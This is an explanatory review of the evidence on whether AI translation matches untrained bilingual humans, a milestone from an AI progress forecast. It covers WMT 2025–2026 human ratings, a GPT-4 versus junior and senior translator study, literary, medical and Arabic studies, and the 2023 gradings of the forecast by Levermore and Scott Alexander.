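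In English–Chinese, ten machine translation systems scored higher than the human reference. The winner, Algharb, was built on Qwen 3, a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 39 annotators agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.23 on the passages they all rated, so the exact order is uncertain. In Japanese–Chinese, professionals rated the human translation highest, but its lead of 0.9 points is less than one minor error per passage if a minor error deducts one point. None of the pairs rated by people that year had Chinese as the source language, so these results provide no new evidence on Microsoft's 2018 claim.

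The Arabic test used Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken variety in Egypt, rather than the Modern Standard Arabic of most newspapers and official documents. GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the human translation. Gemini scored 60.6, and about half of the systems scored under 5. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian, so many of the low scores probably reflect use of the wrong variety rather than an inability to translate into Arabic. AI Impacts did not say which Arabic it meant. If it meant the standard written language, WMT's result provides little direct evidence, but one system's near-tie in the less written variety is encouraging.

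### Were the human translations any good?

WMT's reference translations vary in quality, which matters most where a machine beat the reference. In 2025, professional agencies translated the texts to a common brief, but a different sponsor paid for each language pair, so no single agency or standard covered them all. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations may contain errors and are not necessarily revised as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel.

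The organisers checked the references by having two LLMs score them. The English–Russian reference got the lowest average, 69.7, and human raters also put it far behind the best machine, so the machines' largest win was over the weakest reference. But the English–Icelandic reference got the second-lowest average, 72.9, even though human raters put it 10 points ahead of every machine. One of the two LLMs was not designed to support Icelandic and may have underrated it. Because the LLMs gave similar scores to the weakest and strongest references, their scores can't establish which of the others are good.

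The official English–Serbian ratings got a better check, from a machine translation researcher with experience as a translator, who found invented words that raters had missed and correct passages that they had marked as errors. The researcher then re-rated nine of the translations on 40 documents. The human translation did somewhat better than in the official results and was about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, but Gemini still scored higher. Of the 15 translated passages in which the researcher found no errors, 7 were by Gemini, 5 by Shy-hunyuan-MT and 3 by people.

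Some human reference translations had an advantage over the machine translations. For Czech speech, the human translators worked from transcripts corrected against the video, while the systems received the uncorrected ones.

Doubts about the quality of the reference translations are a strong objection to any claim that machines have surpassed careful professionals, but a weaker objection to the claim that they have reached the milestone. Beating a reference still counts towards the milestone unless the reference is worse than an untrained bilingual's translation, and there is little sign that WMT's references were that bad, except possibly the Russian one.

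### The 2026 ratings

WMT (2026) announced plans to have people rate nearly all of that year's systems and to compare translations directly with one another. Each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal tone or follow a glossary. The organisers also encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output (post-editing), and had no references for many language pairs. Because post-edited references are partly machine output, translations made from scratch are more useful for comparing machines with humans.

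By 2026, general LLMs could compete without further training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translated a document and then revised it seven times. Gemini compared the eight versions from each model in pairs and chose an overall winner. It judged each pair in both orders because LLM judges are sensitive to position. The university's entry was among the six strongest machine entries.

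Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered a system, recomputed the results for 16 language pairs from the ratings WMT released. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. Post-edited human translation came second when every document counted equally, but eighth, behind six participating systems, when every passage counted equally. The ranking is only a rough guide because human translations existed for only six of the pairs and raters had scored the entries on different passages.

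Comparing scores on identical passages is fairer. On those passages, the team's own entry scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch. It scored 5.9 points below the average of the six strongest machine entries across all 16 pairs, and about 5.3 points below that average in the six pairs that had human translations. The best machines were therefore probably about level with the human translators, though this indirect estimate could easily be off by a few points.

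Human raters preferred translations from scratch to post-edited ones, but the LLM judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) gave post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge might reward polish, or might penalise the freer choices that people make when they translate without a machine draft. The human raters' preference favours the second explanation, and is a good reason not to rely on LLM judges for the milestone.

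In 2026, the machines' main weakness was material that depended on more than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. The results add little about Czech, Chinese and Arabic, the three languages AI Impacts named, because the pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed had no human translations into any of them, though they did have some from Czech into German and from Chinese into Japanese.

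## Translators of known skill, other kinds of text, and the graders' verdicts

The most direct test of the milestone would have a current LLM and untrained bilinguals translate the same texts, then ask people to compare the translations without knowing which is which. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest studies used junior professionals, who made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4, and translation students, who scored well below Google Translate. Other studies cover fiction, medical text and Arabic. Two people graded the forecast in 2023, and both recorded the milestone as unmet, but on weak evidence.

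### GPT-4 against junior, medium and senior translators

In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) hired junior, medium and senior translators from a Chinese translation company. A junior might be a graduate student of the language with one or two years in the industry. Medium translators had three to five years' experience or were native speakers of the target language. Seniors had at least ten years' experience, a professional certificate and near-perfect marks in the company's tests. The team asked all of them to work without machine translation.

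The test had 1,600 sentences, all originally written in the source language. They covered general text in both directions between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi, along with technology and biomedical news from Chinese into English. Two experts marked errors using MQM, without knowing who or what had produced each translation, and two more checked their work. The results below come from *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators*, the fuller version the team published in November 2024. The scores reflect how much of the text each error affects, not just the number of errors.

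| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, a neural translation system | 29.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 3.7 |
| Junior | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Senior | 12.0 | 1.8 |

GPT-4's score was about 12% worse than the junior translators' for minor errors and 13% worse for major ones. Those gaps are small enough to count as "about as good", and junior translators have training and paid practice that an untrained bilingual lacks. GPT-4's score for major errors was twice as bad as the senior translators', but the milestone doesn't require a machine to match them.

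However, everyone translated single sentences, which hides the kind of inconsistency that Läubli and colleagues found in whole articles. The company's grades are also only a rough guide to skill, since the medium translators did worse than the juniors on accuracy. The breakdown by language shows how much the results varied. Each cell gives the accuracy error score, then the fluency error score, with a major error counting three times as much as a minor one.

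| Translator | English–Russian | Chinese–English | Chinese–Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.8 / 14.1 | 29.6 / 35.0 | 44.4 / 22.8 |
| Junior | 8.5 / 17.1 | 36.0 / 34.2 | none available |
| Medium | 15.1 / 14.8 | 37.6 / 23.0 | 59.0 / 22.8 |
| Senior | 15.8 / 14.2 | 12.4 / 7.6 | 45.4 / 15.2 |

In English–Russian, GPT-4 was level with the seniors, while the juniors beat both on accuracy. This odd result suggests that much of the variation comes from differences between individual translators. The Chinese–Hindi results conflict between versions of the paper. In the July version, GPT-4 did worst, behind even SeamlessM4T. In the November version, it is close to the seniors on accuracy, and SeamlessM4T's accuracy score is more than four times as bad. The Hindi result is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

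GPT-4's results are least favourable for Chinese into English, where it did worse than the juniors in general news, technology and biomedicine. The gap in accuracy ranged from 13% in technology to 32% in biomedicine, and the gap in fluency from 33% in technology to 73% in general news. The 73% gap is too large for GPT-4 to count as "about as good" as a junior at writing fluent general news, though an untrained bilingual might not write as well as the junior did.

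GPT-4 typically erred by phrasing things literally and by translating names word by word, where a person would have looked them up. But the human translators made mistakes that GPT-4 avoided. One translated a statement that an athlete named Daley was "entering his 2nd year" as saying that he was two years old.

This experiment used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Newer LLMs have since outranked professional reference translations in several WMT language pairs, but nobody seems to have used one to repeat the comparison with junior and senior translators.

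### Students and untrained bilinguals

The translators in Alkhofi (2025), *Man vs. machine*, were closer to the milestone's human standard. They were 20 Saudi students in the final project course of a degree in English and translation. Alkhofi took 22 short samples from their English-to-Arabic coursework and ran the English originals through Google Translate. 22 instructors rated both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. Google Translate averaged 3.73 and the students 2.77.

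This large gap favours a free public tool over people with more training than the milestone's human. But the students may have had weaker English than that person, since Alkhofi notes that their proficiency varied. They were also doing coursework, perhaps without much care. Alkhofi cites an earlier comparison from Korean into English, in which machine translation often beat intermediate learners on vocabulary and grammar. That is even weaker evidence, because intermediate learners aren't fluent.

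Researchers more often use untrained bilinguals as judges, as Toral and colleagues did in 2018. In a newer example, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two groups rated the same English–Russian translations of news, fiction, social media posts and speech from 2024. One group was made up of 13 professional translators, who spent a median of more than six minutes on each version of a passage. The other was made up of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who didn't need any translation experience.

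| Translation | Score from bilingual evaluators | Score from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer's system | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Human reference | 73.0 | 83.9 |

The bilingual evaluators scored two machines above the human translation, while the professionals rated the human translation equal to the better machine's. The professionals' ratings suggest that the best machines were more accurate than the human translator but less fluent, much as Popel and colleagues had found for Czech news in 2020. People who score a machine's translation above a professional's probably could not write a better translation than the machine's themselves. This evidence for the milestone is indirect, but it covers four kinds of text and comes from people roughly like the translators the milestone describes.

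### Fiction

Fiction is hard for machines to translate, and the best recent study of it also had the strongest human competitors. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin et al., 2026) used roughly the first 8,000 words of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each of which already had a published English translation by a professional. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced a second translation of each, drafting, reviewing and revising it in stages. Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two books without knowing which was which, and a day later compared them again in passages of about 300 words.

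After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the published translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a lead that chance could explain (p = 0.148). Passage by passage, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), a significant difference. They marked about 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine version, compared with 43 in the published one. The share of passages in which they preferred the machine version ranged from 4% for one novel to 88% for another. Even so, they correctly identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 pairs, about what they would achieve by guessing.

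In one reader's example, from Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, the machine translated too literally. It wrote "his legs refuse obedience", while in the published version the legs "won't do what they're told to". Inexperienced translators have the same fault. Yan and colleagues found about as much unnatural phrasing in junior translators' work as in GPT-4's, and much less in the work of more experienced translators.

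Readers preferred the machine to a published literary translator in about a third of passages, which an untrained bilingual would be unlikely to achieve. However, they judged only the English, so they could have missed a mistranslation that read well. LLMs also write best in English, so the result may not hold for novels translated from English into other languages.

### Medical, legal and conversational text

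Machines seemed to do well on specialised text even before LLMs. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) reports that ten professionals who corrected specialised translations in three language pairs changed other professionals' work almost as much as the machine's. They found similar problems with terminology and omissions in both.

Hospitals have since produced some of the most careful comparisons, because a mistranslation can hurt someone. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families into 148 sections. Professional translators scored a human and a machine translation of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error serious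 enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These results seem to show that machines have not reached the milestone, especially in Chinese, but the machine tested was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural translation system rather than an LLM. The hospital had compared it with an LLM on only two documents per language, and chose it partly because staff worried that an LLM would invent things. The table therefore doesn't show what a leading lab could build. An untrained bilingual, the milestone's standard of comparison, might also make more dangerous mistakes than a medical translator.

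Later studies of LLMs are more encouraging, though they don't compare the models with human translators. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the results accurate. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* covers 2,450 conversational exchanges between doctors and patients. ChatGPT's median scores were at the top of the scale, well above those of the other two tools. This is useful evidence because the text is colloquial and neither language is English.

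*Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, an older study, reports that almost all participants at first preferred a human translation of a medical questionnaire to ChatGPT-4's. After a round of corrections, they were evenly divided. But translators had checked the human version by translating it back into the original language, which few untrained bilinguals would do.

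The evidence on legal text is the thinnest. *Differentiating DeepSeek AI-generated translations from NMT translations and human translations* cites research in which LLMs had trouble maintaining the long conditionals and stacked relative clauses of Chinese legal writing. Amateurs would struggle with those too, and without a direct comparison it is hard to say whether they or the LLMs would do worse.

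### Arabic

LLMs handle standard written Arabic much better than the spoken varieties. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tests 16 LLMs on translation from English into 16 dialects. Most translated well into Modern Standard Arabic, but many used it even when asked for a dialect. GPT-4.1-mini and Jais-2-70B, an Arabic-specialised model, did best overall. The test texts may have been in the models' training data, so high scores are less reliable than low ones.

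The LLMs' weakness in dialects matters for the milestone only if Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic counts as a popular language in its own right. Many LLMs would then fall short in that language, but the milestone requires only one system to succeed.

Two smaller studies tested particular models in Arabic. *Emerging techniques in Arabic natural language processing* summarises a comparison between ChatGPT-4o and two professionals who corrected Google Translate's output. Three experts generally judged the corrected version better, but a comparison with professionals doesn't bear much on an amateur standard. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, experts rated three LLMs on five reports and scored Gemini highest and ChatGPT lowest. The paper recommends that a radiologist check every translation, because a single error, such as naming the wrong side of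 the body, could change what the patient understands.

### The gradings of 2023

In early 2023, Patrick Levermore graded all 32 of the 2016 forecasts in Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and marked the translation milestone as false. Scott Alexander, who was working on a similar project, replied that he had counted it as true after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. He asked whether Levermore had a specific source, and Levermore offered what he called "questionable anecdata".

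He had asked three acquaintances. Two were fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation, and the third had taken a university module in it. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He also pointed to the English edition of *Le Monde*, where agencies translated with the help of AI and journalists edited the results. He knew of an organisation that still paid bilingual students without translation training to translate between English and Chinese with AI's help.

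Two of the acquaintances fit the milestone's human standard exactly, unlike the translators in most published studies. But they were judging their own ability and knew which translations were the machine's, which probably matters a lot. In the novel experiment by Ferstler and colleagues, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 comparisons, and Alkhofi found that instructors tended to credit the better translations to students. By contrast, another commenter on Levermore's post, who spoke English and Italian, said ChatGPT usually translated better than they did, except for idioms.

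The other two reasons are weaker. *Le Monde* needs text fit for a national newspaper, so it would have to edit an untrained bilingual's work too. The bilingual students are the right comparison, but an employer may keep them for many reasons, such as their ability to take responsibility for a mistake or ask the author what a sentence means. A person working with AI may also do better than either alone. More importantly, the forecast was about feasibility, and no employer can replace its translators with a system that a lab could build but hasn't. Levermore allowed that businesses might be lagging behind.

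He also used a stricter definition of "feasible" than the survey's. Since labs would need up to a year to build a system, he counted a task as feasible 5.5 years after the survey if a lab had publicly achieved it by 6.5 years, in February 2023. He acknowledged that this was conservative, because a lab might have succeeded in private or never tried. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 in March 2023, just after the cutoff. Levermore later wrote that it probably met the survey's essay-writing milestone and seemed to have been fully developed by February, but he left his table unchanged because it hadn't been public. The same objection applies to translation if GPT-4 could already translate well enough by then.

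Levermore's verdict that the milestone was unmet helped the forecasters' score. He used the answers of those who gave dates and rounded down to the probability for the last date that had passed, which was 10% for translation. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. With the milestone unmet, translation contributed (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Had he marked it as met, the forecasters would have looked too cautious. Translation would have contributed (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the average over all 32 milestones would have worsened from 0.21 to roughly 0.24.

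Alexander's quick tests are no better as evidence than Levermore's acquaintances. He didn't say which languages or texts he tried, and a few tests can't establish how well a system translates "most types of text" or "most popular languages". He had changed his verdict by June 2023, when he published a table showing the milestone as not yet reached. He called the grading "hard and subjective" and gave no reason for his verdict on this milestone. Levermore's reply may have persuaded him, or the other judges he mentions may have disagreed with his first view.

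Nobody seems to have published a new grading of the translation forecast since 2024. Levermore said in 2023 that he would probably update his post in a year, but it still shows his original verdict on translation.
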